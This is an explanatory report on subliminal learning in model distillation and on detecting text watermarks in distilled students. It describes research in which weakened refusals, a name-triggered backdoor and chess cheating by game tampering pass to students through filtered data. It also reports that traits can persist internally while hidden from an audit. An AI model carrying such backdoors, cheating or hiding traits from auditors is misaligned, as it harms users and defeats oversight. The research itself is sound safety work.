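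Experiments show that a teacher's weakened refusals can pass to a student trained on its harmless answers in one round of distillation, and that a preference for owls can persist through ten rounds. In both cases, teacher and student started from the same weights. A Qwen model trained on Claude's replies would not share Claude's starting weights, and transfer between different models seems to be much weaker.

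### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student never received the system prompt, but it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B.

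The preference passed between models built from the same base model but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student share their starting weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, can't increase the student's loss on the teacher's own training objective. The proof doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer.

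The numbers must carry some trace of the owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher chooses. A student with the same weights can imitate those choices by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour the animal. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from a cat-loving teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference for cats.

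### Weakened refusals

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's reduced tendency to refuse harmful requests passes to its student. They made teachers from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B, by suppressing the refusal direction in their activations to varying degrees. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They trained a control student on the original model's own answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged every model's replies to 100 harmful requests.

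König and colleagues calculate the transfer ratio as the student's change relative to its control, divided by the teacher's change:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{weakened teacher}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}$$

ASR stands for attack success rate. The harmless training alone weakened the control student's refusals by only 2 points for Qwen and 1 point for Llama.

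| Weakening of the teacher | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% (control) | – | 1% | 2% (control) | – |
| Mild | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Moderate | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Strong | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Strongest | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

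For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama it is (33 − 2)/(97 − 1) = 31/96, or 0.32. However, 19% of that Llama teacher's outputs were repetitive or broken, compared with 1% at the next setting down, so König and colleagues consider 0.25 more reliable.

Llama seems to have a threshold, since its student stayed about as cautious as the control until the teacher answered nearly every harmful request. Qwen's student became less cautious at each step in the table. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training resists the hidden signal up to a point. At the moderate setting, Llama's student answered 5 of the 100 harmful requests. It would have answered about 13 if Llama's ratio had already been 0.25, and the difference is probably not due to chance. But no Llama teacher answered between 45% and 94% of harmful requests, so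 the change could be gradual within that range.

The trait may not have been fully hidden. König and colleagues removed broken replies but didn't screen the rest for signs of weakened caution. A model that can't refuse may also drop warnings from its harmless answers, and a careful reader could notice their absence. They also didn't train a student on answers from a teacher steered in a random direction, so some of the rise could come from disturbing the teacher in any way.

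*Mechanist* (2026) reports an experiment with stricter filtering. Its teacher gave unsafe advice about laboratory work, and the student trained only on the teacher's safe replies. The student then gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory-safety questions, up from 20.3% before training. A control student, trained on safe replies from an ordinary teacher, gave unsafe answers to 18.3%.

How much of a trait passes to the student also depends on the subject of the prompts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B teachers trained to give harmful answers on medicine or sport. On average, the teachers gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test prompts, against 6.7% for the original model. Students trained on the teachers' answers to harmless general prompts reached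 57.6%, an increase about two-thirds as large as the teachers'. Students trained on the teachers' mathematics solutions reached only 25.6%, an increase about a quarter as large as the teachers', although the mathematics set was more than six times the size of the general one. A chain built on mathematics, like the one from R1 to Qwen2.5-3B, may therefore carry fewer hidden traits than one built on general conversation.

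### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Subliminal learning can also transmit more complicated traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. The teacher answered in French for 95.5% of prompts that included a woman's name, and students trained on its number lists did so for 23.5%. Neither the teacher nor the students answered any other prompts in French. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, while the original model did so in 10.9%.

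These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million of the teacher's number lists, instead of 90,000, to pass on the backdoor without these probabilities. Even then, the backdoor appeared in at most 17% of replies to prompts with women's names.

Letter counting transferred more easily through ordinary text. A teacher trained to count letters reached 95.2% accuracy, and a student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. The transfer ratio, which is the share of the initial accuracy gap between student and teacher that the student closed, was 0.48.

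### Does the student need the same starting weights?

Blank and colleagues found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in either direction. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, Qwen named the cat as its favourite animal in 1.2% of replies, down from 2.0%. Their explanation is that the two models represent concepts differently, so a shift that helps OLMo predict OLMo's numbers does not help Qwen predict them.

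Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with letter counting. An NVIDIA Nemotron model scored 9.5% after training on answers from a Qwen teacher skilled at the task, compared with 9.3% for the control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the skill.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion. They found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, and concluded that none of these has to match. The two studies looked for transfer in quite different ways:

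| | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two 7-billion-parameter models trained to follow instructions | Mostly small pretrained models, including many with 160 million parameters |
| Source of the teacher's preference | A system prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Student's training | Number lists | Number lists under many settings, or the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote |
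| Measure | How often the student names the animal | The probability it gives to the animal's name |

In the number experiments, Tang and colleagues counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% passed, and the median rise among them was 2.5 points. A study with few runs and a coarser measure could easily miss an effect that small. Tang and colleagues' strongest results between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

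Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, appearing in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer had an obvious source, because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities even where neither model wrote one. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

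The amount of data matters too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer from Qwen to Llama when the student trained on a million number sequences. Their results also help to explain why some researchers had concluded that subliminal learning happens only with LoRA. With about 26,000 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student that updated all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, while one that trained a very small LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that full training can also produce subliminal learning but needs far more data. König and colleagues used LoRA, so a developer that trained all of a student's weights on the same answers might see less transfer.

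Preferences seem to cross between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Follow-up work that Feng and colleagues discuss attributes this to faint signs of the preference left in the filtered prose. The original filters had missed these signs, but people and AI judges could often identify them. A trait that crosses between unrelated models in this way is therefore easier for an auditor to find.

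Hidden transfer therefore doesn't strictly require shared weights, but it is usually much stronger with them. In the chain from R1 to Qwen2.5-3B, the models differ at both hops, so a hidden trait in R1 would probably become much weaker. The risk is greater where B and C start from the same open model. C could then acquire hidden traits that B picked up in its own training, including some that A never had.

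### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (September 2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed one hidden trait through ten rounds of distillation. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls. Each teacher then wrote 30,000 number lists. A filter kept only replies made of digits and punctuation, and a fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on them. That student wrote the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on to the tenth generation. Only the first teacher in each chain trained on text about owls.

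Vo and colleagues asked each model 20 questions that required it to choose an animal, repeated each question three times, and counted the replies that mentioned owls. The teachers mentioned owls every time. The average across the three chains was 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1%, or 38 of 180 replies, in the tenth. The original Qwen model mentioned owls in none of 300 replies. The decline slowed over the generations, with each one keeping on average about 86% of the previous one's rate between the first and fifth, and about 93% between the fifth and tenth.

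The researchers also measured how far each student's activations had moved from those of the original Qwen model, along the direction in which owl training had moved the teachers' activations. To keep the measurement independent, they took the direction for each chain from the teachers of the other two chains. In one of the later layers, the tenth-generation students still showed 57.5% of their teachers' shift, so this shift faded more slowly than the behaviour.

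"Silenced expression" is Vo and colleagues' term for a trait that remains in a model's activations but doesn't appear in its replies. They produced it by removing Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout the students' training. Without the prompt, none of the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in any of their 60 replies, but the internal shift remained for all 20 questions. The original teachers still mentioned owls in at least 75% of replies without the prompt, so the question format wasn't the cause.

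To check that the remaining shift was related to owls, the researchers added it to the activations of the original Qwen model. Without the default prompt, that model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of replies, although the students the shift came from never mentioned them. Shifts from two control chains had no such effect. An auditor who tested a student only under an unfamiliar system prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that it had lost the trait. The internal test would be hard to use in a real audit because it requires access to the teachers or prior knowledge of the trait.

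These three chains were not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their number lists passed the filter. Across eight teachers trained in the same way, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, even though all eight mentioned owls in every test reply. In another chain, the teacher wrote so much text instead of numbers that few examples remained for the first student, and the trait disappeared. The experiment shows that a hidden trait can last for ten hops, but the trait may fade at different rates with other teachers.

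### Traits that readers can see

In an earlier study, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. Each model wrote the training data for the next, and its replies could express the trait openly. When every generation started from the same original model, the traits mostly stayed constant or faded. With enough data, a mystical tone lasted for at least 20 generations without growing stronger.

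Amplification was rare and hard to reproduce. It occurred in 12 of 270 runs that trained models on free-form documents. In the strongest chat examples, it usually disappeared when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, and the models' writing often deteriorated into fragments or strings of emoji.

Traits did grow reliably under one method, which started each model from its predecessor's weights and trained it to prefer the predecessor's replies over the original model's. Starting each model from the original model's weights instead removed nearly all of this growth. As with refusals, what C inherits may therefore depend on whether its developers start from B's weights. Most experiments on hidden traits cover only models that don't start from their predecessor's weights.

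Vo and colleagues describe Roe and colleagues' study as the closest to their own, but they compare the rates of decay only in general terms. An AI judge scored Roe and colleagues' models on how strongly they expressed each trait, and those scores aren't comparable with a count of owls. In both studies, repeated copying from a fresh start usually preserved or weakened a trait.

### A simple forecast for two hops

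König and colleagues measured only one hop and left open whether the effect accumulates. The simplest forecast is to multiply the ratios. For Qwen, if each hop passes on 0.61 of the previous change, the share left after $n$ hops is $0.61^n$, or 0.37 after two. Qwen's original teacher had become 88 points less safe, so C would be about 33 points less safe than its control, with an attack success rate of about 39%. With Llama's ratio of 0.32, the share left after two hops would be 0.10.

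This forecast assumes that the ratio is the same at every hop and for changes of every size. It also assumes that all students start from the same weights and train on the same kind and amount of data, and that nobody adds other data or safety training between hops. Few real chains would meet all these conditions.

König and colleagues' results contradict the assumption of a constant ratio. For Qwen, B would have an attack success rate of 60%, close to that of the moderately weakened teacher, whose ratio was 0.35. At that ratio, C would be about 19 points less safe than its control, or 21% of the original change instead of 37%. For Llama, B's rate of 33% falls in the range where teachers passed on almost nothing, so the effect might not reach C.

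The owl chains, by contrast, kept more of the trait than forecast. The first hop kept 56%, and at that rate about 5% would have remained after five hops and 0.3% after ten. The chains kept about 30% and 21%. Vo and colleagues point out that the first hop was unusual, because the teacher had learned from text about owls and its student learned from numbers. In every later hop, both teacher and student had learned from numbers. The same could happen with refusals, because König and colleagues changed their teachers' activations directly, while B would have acquired its weakness through training.

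The figure of 0.37 could therefore be too high or too low. The trait may also change between A and C. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students often gained a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, such as a preference for green from a teacher that preferred emerald. The teacher and student shared a base model in all 900 cases, and in 678 of them some other trait increased more than the teacher's. Testing C only for A's exact trait might therefore miss a related one.

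### Do safe traits travel as well?

If hidden signals can carry weakened refusals, they might also carry caution. The best evidence comes from Askin and colleagues, who reversed their experiment. They first trained students to give harmful answers, then used a safety-aligned teacher to retrain them on general prompts. This restored the students almost to the original model's level of safety. Harmful teachers, by contrast, passed on only part of their behaviour to safe students.

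That suggests safe traits pass on more easily than unsafe ones, but the comparison wasn't equal. Askin and colleagues filtered visible harm out of the harmful teachers' answers but kept all of the safe teachers' answers, so the safe teachers' students could learn from openly careful replies.

Those students had also gone through extensive safety training before the researchers made them harmful with a small amount of further training. Askin and colleagues suggest that this history may explain the difference. Restoring a behaviour that a model once had could be much easier than teaching it a new one, just as *SafeSteer* could strengthen refusals only in models that already had them.

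The test also measured harmful advice, and a student could stop giving bad medical advice without learning to refuse dangerous requests. König and colleagues tested only teachers with weakened refusals. Caution was not among the seven traits in Roe and colleagues' chains, and Vo and colleagues followed only the owl trait. These studies don't show whether a teacher's caution can pass through harmless answers, even over one hop, to a student that was never cautious.

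König and colleagues' method could test this if researchers strengthened the refusal direction in the teacher instead of weakening it. The control students in the original study answered only 2% and 6% of harmful requests, which leaves little room for improvement. The test would need a student that had never learned to refuse and a teacher built from the same pretrained weights as the student.

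## Does a watermark survive in the student and in the student's student?

A watermark is a hidden signal that a provider adds deliberately. It can pass between unrelated models because it lies in the choice of words, which every student copies, whereas hidden preferences such as the owl trait passed mainly between models with the same starting weights. After one hop, a provider can often detect its watermark in the student if most of the student's training text carried it. Researchers know much less about a second hop, but the one-hop results suggest that an ordinary watermark would usually be too faint to detect in the student's student.

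### How a key settles the choice of words

A model that has written "The weather today was cold and" could sensibly continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally decides which. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark replaces this number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words fit them.

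The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Gumbel-max, the scheme that Meta's TextSeal builds on. As Sander and colleagues describe it, the software gives each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, computed from the token, the preceding tokens and the key. If the model's probability for the token is $p_v$, the software picks:

$$x = \arg\max_v R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5, and their keyed numbers are 0.9 and 0.3. Raising each number to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability gives $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the model writes "overcast", which has the higher result. The keyed numbers change with the preceding words, so the model might write "grey" in another context. If "grey" had a probability of 0.99 and "overcast" 0.01, the model would write "grey" despite its lower keyed number, because $0.3^{1/0.99}$ is about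 0.30 and $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003.

This method picks each token exactly as often as the model would without a watermark, averaged over all possible keys, so the text needn't get worse. SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that picks tokens through a keyed tournament, shares this property. When Google DeepMind tried it on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings showed no significant difference. An older method, the green list, changes the model's probabilities by giving a bonus to a keyed part of the vocabulary.

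To look for a Gumbel-max mark, the key holder recomputes the number $R_t$ for each token in a text and adds up a score:

$$S = -\sum_{t} \ln(1 - R_t)$$

Each token adds 1 to the score on average in unmarked text, but in marked text a token chosen over one equally likely alternative adds 1.5, because tokens with high numbers tend to be chosen. A marked passage with 100 such choices would score about 150, while unmarked text of the same length would score about 100 and exceed 125 only about 1% of the time. A token that the model was nearly certain to write adds about 1 whether or not the text is marked, so watermarks are sparse in factual passages and code.

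### How a student picks up the mark

If a teacher gives "overcast" and "grey" equal probability, a student trained on enough of its unwatermarked text would learn to do the same. With a watermark, the key produces the same numbers whenever the same words come before the choice, so the teacher tends to pick "overcast" again, and the student learns to give it a higher probability. This bias would average out over many keys, but if the provider keeps the same key, the training text favours the same choices throughout.

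The student has to learn each of these patterns separately, because the numbers that follow one sequence of words can't be used to predict those that follow another. The watermark is therefore harder to learn when the provider combines more preceding tokens with the key. A single token recurs often in the training text, but a particular run of three may appear only once or twice, so the student has less chance to learn what follows it.

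To find the trace in a student's outputs, the provider asks the student many questions and uses the key to score its tokens, counting only those that follow sequences in the teacher's marked text. A provider that also has the student's weights can run marked text through the student and check which token it predicts at each position. This is more efficient because the provider can score a prediction after every sequence in the marked text.

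### The radioactivity experiments of 2024

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that training a language model on watermarked text leaves detectable traces. They had a chat version of Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers under a green-list watermark. They then trained the original Llama on sets with 0% to 100% watermarked examples and reported a p-value for each test, which is the chance that a model with no exposure to the watermark would score at least as high.

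With access to the student's weights, a test for the watermark gave a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the training examples were watermarked. With the student's outputs alone, the test needed at least 10%. A provider that had kept the exact replies the student trained on could detect the watermark at 1%, even without the weights, but providers will seldom know which replies those were, especially if the student's developers bought access through a reseller.

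The researchers also found a serious source of false alarms. A student's answers can repeat phrases from the provider's marked prompts, and counting those repeats inflates the score. Before the researchers excluded the repeats, the output test gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for a model that had never trained on marked text. An accused developer would therefore want to know which tokens the test counted.

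The student's developers might weaken the trace by training the student further. When the researchers trained a student a second time, on human-written text, the average p-value in the weights-based test rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. That is still very strong evidence, but the test used the student's weights, which the provider of a closed model wouldn't hand over.

### What companies mark now

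Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text. Sander and colleagues note that Google has deployed SynthID in Gemini, and United Nations University, citing industry coverage, reports that Google also uses it for photos, audio and video.

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50 of the act has required providers serving the EU market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August. Systems already on the market have until the end of the year to comply, according to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026).

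Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* currently lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermarks apply worldwide. They may be unreliable in six of the older models under some settings. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other organisations.

That detector checks whether Claude likely helped write a piece of text. Testing whether a model learned from Claude takes a different procedure and far more text. Anthropic presents the watermark as a transparency measure and doesn't claim it will detect distillation.

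The watermark also came too late for the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February and June. It could help with later campaigns, but Anthropic says the accused companies wanted Claude largely for coding, and code is one of the places where the watermark is weakest.

### The watermark-basin test

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published a test that relies less on exact sequences of words recurring. They began by comparing two students of the same teacher, one trained on marked solutions to mathematics problems and the other on unmarked ones. Let $m$ be the change that marked training made to the first student's weights, and $u$ the change that unmarked training made to the second's. The part of the first change that the second can't account for is:

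$$w = m - \frac{m \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

The fraction measures how much of the first change points in the same direction as the second, and the formula subtracts that part. The mark disappeared when Chang and colleagues moved the marked student's weights a short way along $w$, but it survived much larger moves along $u$. They call the region where it survives a watermark basin. They mapped the basin for only one student and one key, so its shape may vary more than their map suggests.

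An outsider can't see a closed model's weights, so the test looks for the same pattern in text:

1. The provider has the teacher answer 512 prompts under the real key, then under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. It runs each set of answers through a small clean model, called the probe, and calculates the direction in which training on those answers would move the probe's weights. It does the same for the suspect's answers to about 1,900 other prompts.
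3. It removes the directions that unrelated models' answers share, because any solutions to mathematics problems push the probe in similar ways. Chang and colleagues estimated these from 43 public models.
4. It measures how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches the direction for each key, and ranks the keys.

The p-value comes from the real key's rank among $M$ decoys:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoy keys scoring at least as high}}{M + 1}$$

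If four of the 999 decoys match or beat the real key, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none does, $p$ is 0.001, the lowest value that 999 decoys allow. This works because, if the suspect model never learned from text marked with the real key, that key is no more likely than any decoy to come first. This holds on average over keys, but some keys gave many more false positives than others.

Computing time also limits how low the p-value can go, because a lower value requires more decoy keys. A provider that wanted the 0.00001 reported in 2024 would need 99,999 decoys in addition to the real key. Chang and colleagues put the time to prepare 1,000 keys at about 450 hours on one graphics processor, so 100,000 would take about 45,000 hours. Once the keys are ready, testing a suspect model takes less than two hours.

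The table gives the share of distilled students that the test detected, with the result of the 2024 output test after the slash. Each row covers 1,200 students.

| Preceding tokens combined with the key | At a 5% false-positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% / 71% | 86% / 52% | 79% / 29% |
| Two | 86% / 52% | 78% / 29% | 66% / 12% |
| Three | 80% / 20% | 65% / 7% | 45% / 1.3% |

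To count as detected in the last column, a student had to match the real key more closely than all 999 decoys. The new test did better in every cell. The gap is smaller if the older test gives more weight to places where the teacher had a real choice of words. With one preceding token, that change raised the older test's detection rate for one type of student from 28% to 60% at the strictest threshold, but the new test still detected more.

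The lower rows are probably more relevant to Claude than the easiest setting, because Anthropic describes its key as working with "a few words that come before". Detection also depends on the type of watermark. With three preceding tokens and the strictest threshold, the test detected every student trained on text with a Gumbel-max mark, 78% of those trained on text marked with SynthID, the method behind Claude's mark, and only 34% of those trained on green-list text.

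The choice of teacher mattered about as much. At the same setting, the test detected at least 88% of students from three of the four teachers, but only 30% from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the largest of the four. The older test did worse with gpt-oss than with two of the other teachers, partly because gpt-oss's students repeated fewer short sequences of words.

Chang and colleagues argue that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the mathematics, so a developer could escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted. The smallest models fit this explanation, but one large model, Qwen3-8B-Base, doesn't. Students built on it averaged 87% on school-level word problems, yet the test detected only 24% of them at the hardest setting and strictest threshold. The model may have been good at mathematics before distillation, in which case its students' score is weak evidence of how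 much they learned from the teacher.

### When the trace disappears from the outputs

In the main experiments, all of a student's training solutions carried the mark. Chang and colleagues then replaced some of them with unmarked solutions from the same teacher. With three preceding tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the solutions carried the mark. It detected the mark in more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. The start-up in the imagined chain with the reseller got 30% of its training text from company A, a share between these two levels.

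The 2024 test could detect a 10% share from outputs alone, but it had easier conditions. The green-list mark was strong enough to distort the teacher's text, the key used two preceding tokens, and the student trained on about 14 million tokens. Chang and colleagues' students trained on only 1,900 solutions. The share a test needs therefore varies, and a small share of a very large training set might still leave a detectable trace.

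The provider also has to guess what the student learned from it. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students that had trained on watermarked mathematics solutions, using questions from different subjects. The table again uses three preceding tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, so a result of about 1% is no better than chance.

| Subject of the test | Students detected |
|---|---|
| New problems from the same mathematics collection | 83% |
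| Another collection of harder mathematics problems | 38% |
| School-level word problems | 10% |
| Programming | 4% |
| General chat | 1% |

Finding no watermark in a test on chat would therefore be almost no evidence about whether a developer had distilled the teacher's mathematics. A provider could test many subjects, but it would then have to allow for the greater chance of a false alarm. The 2024 study suggests using a standard statistical method to combine the p-values from separate tests into one.

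Ordinary further training was a bigger problem. After another round of supervised fine-tuning on unmarked examples, the test detected between 1% and 16% of students at a 1% false-positive rate, down from nearly all of them. The students' scores on school-level word problems rose. Their scores on a harder mathematics test fell by 1 to 4 points after one kind of further training and rose by 4 to 5 points after the other, so the developers would have lost little or no mathematical performance.

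The mark was still in the weights. A test that used the weights and the exact solutions the students had trained on detected it in 82% to 100% of the same students. Chang and colleagues describe this test as an idealised check that an outside investigator couldn't run.

Reinforcement learning barely affected detection, but the tests used only 10 to 20 students per group, and the training was light. In one set of runs, reinforcement learning moved the weights at least 50 times less than supervised fine-tuning did. A company that trains a distilled model heavily before release could weaken the trace much more.

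Rewriting the teacher's replies before training also weakens the evidence of the watermark in the student's outputs, although a test that uses the weights can still recover some of it.

A watermark match can't by itself prove that the accused developer used the provider's model. It shows that the student learned from text with the provider's mark, but that text could have come from a public dataset whose origin the developer didn't know. Other people may also be able to forge the mark.

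### Marks designed to be inherited

An ordinary watermark reaches the student as a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to make a mark that students would learn more readily. A standard green list gives the same bonus to every green token, including tokens that a student would hardly ever write. Xu and colleagues estimate the unknown student's behaviour with a stand-in model and adjust each token $t$ in proportion to:

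$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L), \qquad L = \sum_v q_v\, g_v$$

Here $q_t$ is the stand-in's probability for the token, $g_t$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it isn't, and $L$ is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the only green tokens are a likely one at 0.4 and a rare one at 0.01, so $L$ is 0.41. The likely token gets $0.4 \times 0.59 = 0.236$ and the rare one only 0.0059, so most of the mark goes into tokens the student is likely to use.

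This reduced the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy on school-level mathematics. A p-value of 0.01 would still be weak evidence for a public accusation, since about one unrelated model in 100 would have a p-value that low by chance. The method also changes the teacher's probabilities, so a provider that wanted a stronger watermark would have to accept worse answers.

Other marks are habits a reader can see. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its replies with a follow-up question. They then trained three small pretrained models on the replies and tested them without the instruction.

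| Model | Asked a follow-up question | Share of the teacher's rate | With the habit in about a fifth of training replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (teacher) | 90.9% | – | 17.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 80.9% | 88.9% | 15.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73.6% | 80.9% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 41.1% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

Students trained on ordinary replies asked such questions less than 2% of the time, so the habit came from the marked replies. When only a fifth of the replies had the habit, the OLMo student picked it up more strongly than the teacher. Yang and colleagues saw this in one model family and don't have a firm explanation.

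A habit that spreads easily from teacher to student can still be poor evidence of distillation, because many chatbots ask follow-up questions anyway and a developer who notices an unwanted habit can train it away. The controls were small models trained on replies without the habit, so the results don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a finished chatbot as distilled. In a small trial, 20 people rated conversations with the habit about as highly as conversations without it.

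None of these marks can reach a student that receives only grades, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way in part of its campaign. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the mark in the grades. The provider secretly picks a preferred way of answering from several acceptable ones, such as one of two approaches to the same programming problem. Its model grades each answer for quality and, if the answer is good enough, raises or lowers the grade slightly depending on the approach. On a 100-point scale, an answer worth 80 would get 85 if it took the preferred approach and 75 if it took the other.

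Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, these small differences change how the student works. With one secret preference, students took the preferred approach 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary grades. With four preferences at once, the rise was 8 to 15 points. The effect also appeared on test problems from datasets the students hadn't trained on.

The final test flagged all 8 students trained on marked grades and none of 40 other models. With so few models, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 63% and the false-positive rate as high as 9%. Marking grades is promising mainly because it could detect training on grades, which text watermarks can't.

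### After a second hop

Meta's researchers added the watermark to the middle model's text, so it passed through only one of the two distillation steps in the mathematics chain from R1.

GenoTrace, a study of genome models that Yang and colleagues describe in an appendix, also covers a single hop. A 500-million-parameter teacher, not itself trained on watermarked sequences, wrote DNA sequences under a green-list watermark, and a 100-million-parameter student trained on them. Of the student's sequences, 95.5% passed a threshold that about 1% of unwatermarked sequences should pass. When the researchers set the threshold using a student trained on unwatermarked sequences, one sequence was enough to detect the watermark only 45% of the time, but combining ten made detection almost certain.

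The closest work to a test of a second hop puts the watermark in the model's weights. An ordinary watermark is separate software, like DeepSeek's filter, so anyone who runs a model's weights on their own computers can leave it out. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) avoided this problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They trained a few secretly chosen experts to favour a keyed set of words. At a nominal 1% false-positive rate, their test detected an average of 92.5% of texts from the marked models and about 80% of texts from a student of a marked model.

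This result suggests that a mark in one model's weights can pass through its text into another model, and in a chain B would also hold A's mark in its weights. But te Lintelo and colleagues put their mark into the weights directly, while B would have only what it picked up from A's text. They also list KGW-D, which trains a student to produce a watermark by itself, among the methods whose marks survive distillation. A student of that student would be two hops from the original marked text. However, KGW-D's developers want their model to learn the mark, which B's developers would not be trying to do.

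The 2024 experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of an ordinary watermark B would pass on. Sander and colleagues tested for the mark in 100 tokens of the teacher's text and in 30,000 tokens from a student trained entirely on such text. A test's strength, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so the p-values from the two tests imply how strong the mark was per token in each model. The last column is calculated from the averages they published for the green-list watermark.

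| Preceding tokens combined with the key | p-value, 100 teacher tokens | p-value, 30,000 student tokens | Strength per token in the student, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $10^{-8.6}$ | $10^{-43.7}$ | About 14% |
| Two | $10^{-6.4}$ | $10^{-10.2}$ | About 8% |
| Four | $10^{-6.7}$ | $10^{-1.4}$ | About 2% |

The same calculation for their Gumbel-max watermark gives about 15%, 9% and 3%.

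C would learn from B's text, which carries only this faint mark. Supervised fine-tuning fits how often each word follows a given sequence, so text marked throughout at 8% strength should affect C much as a mixture with 8% fully marked text would. Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the text carried the mark. On that comparison, A's watermark would probably be undetectable in C's outputs unless the key used only one preceding token, and even then it would be close to the limit of detection.

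This estimate combines two experiments with different watermarks, models and amounts of data. C's developers might train it on far more of B's text than 1,900 solutions, which would give the faint mark more chance to build up. The owl preference also faded more slowly over later hops than the first hop suggested. But training B further before it taught C would weaken the mark again.

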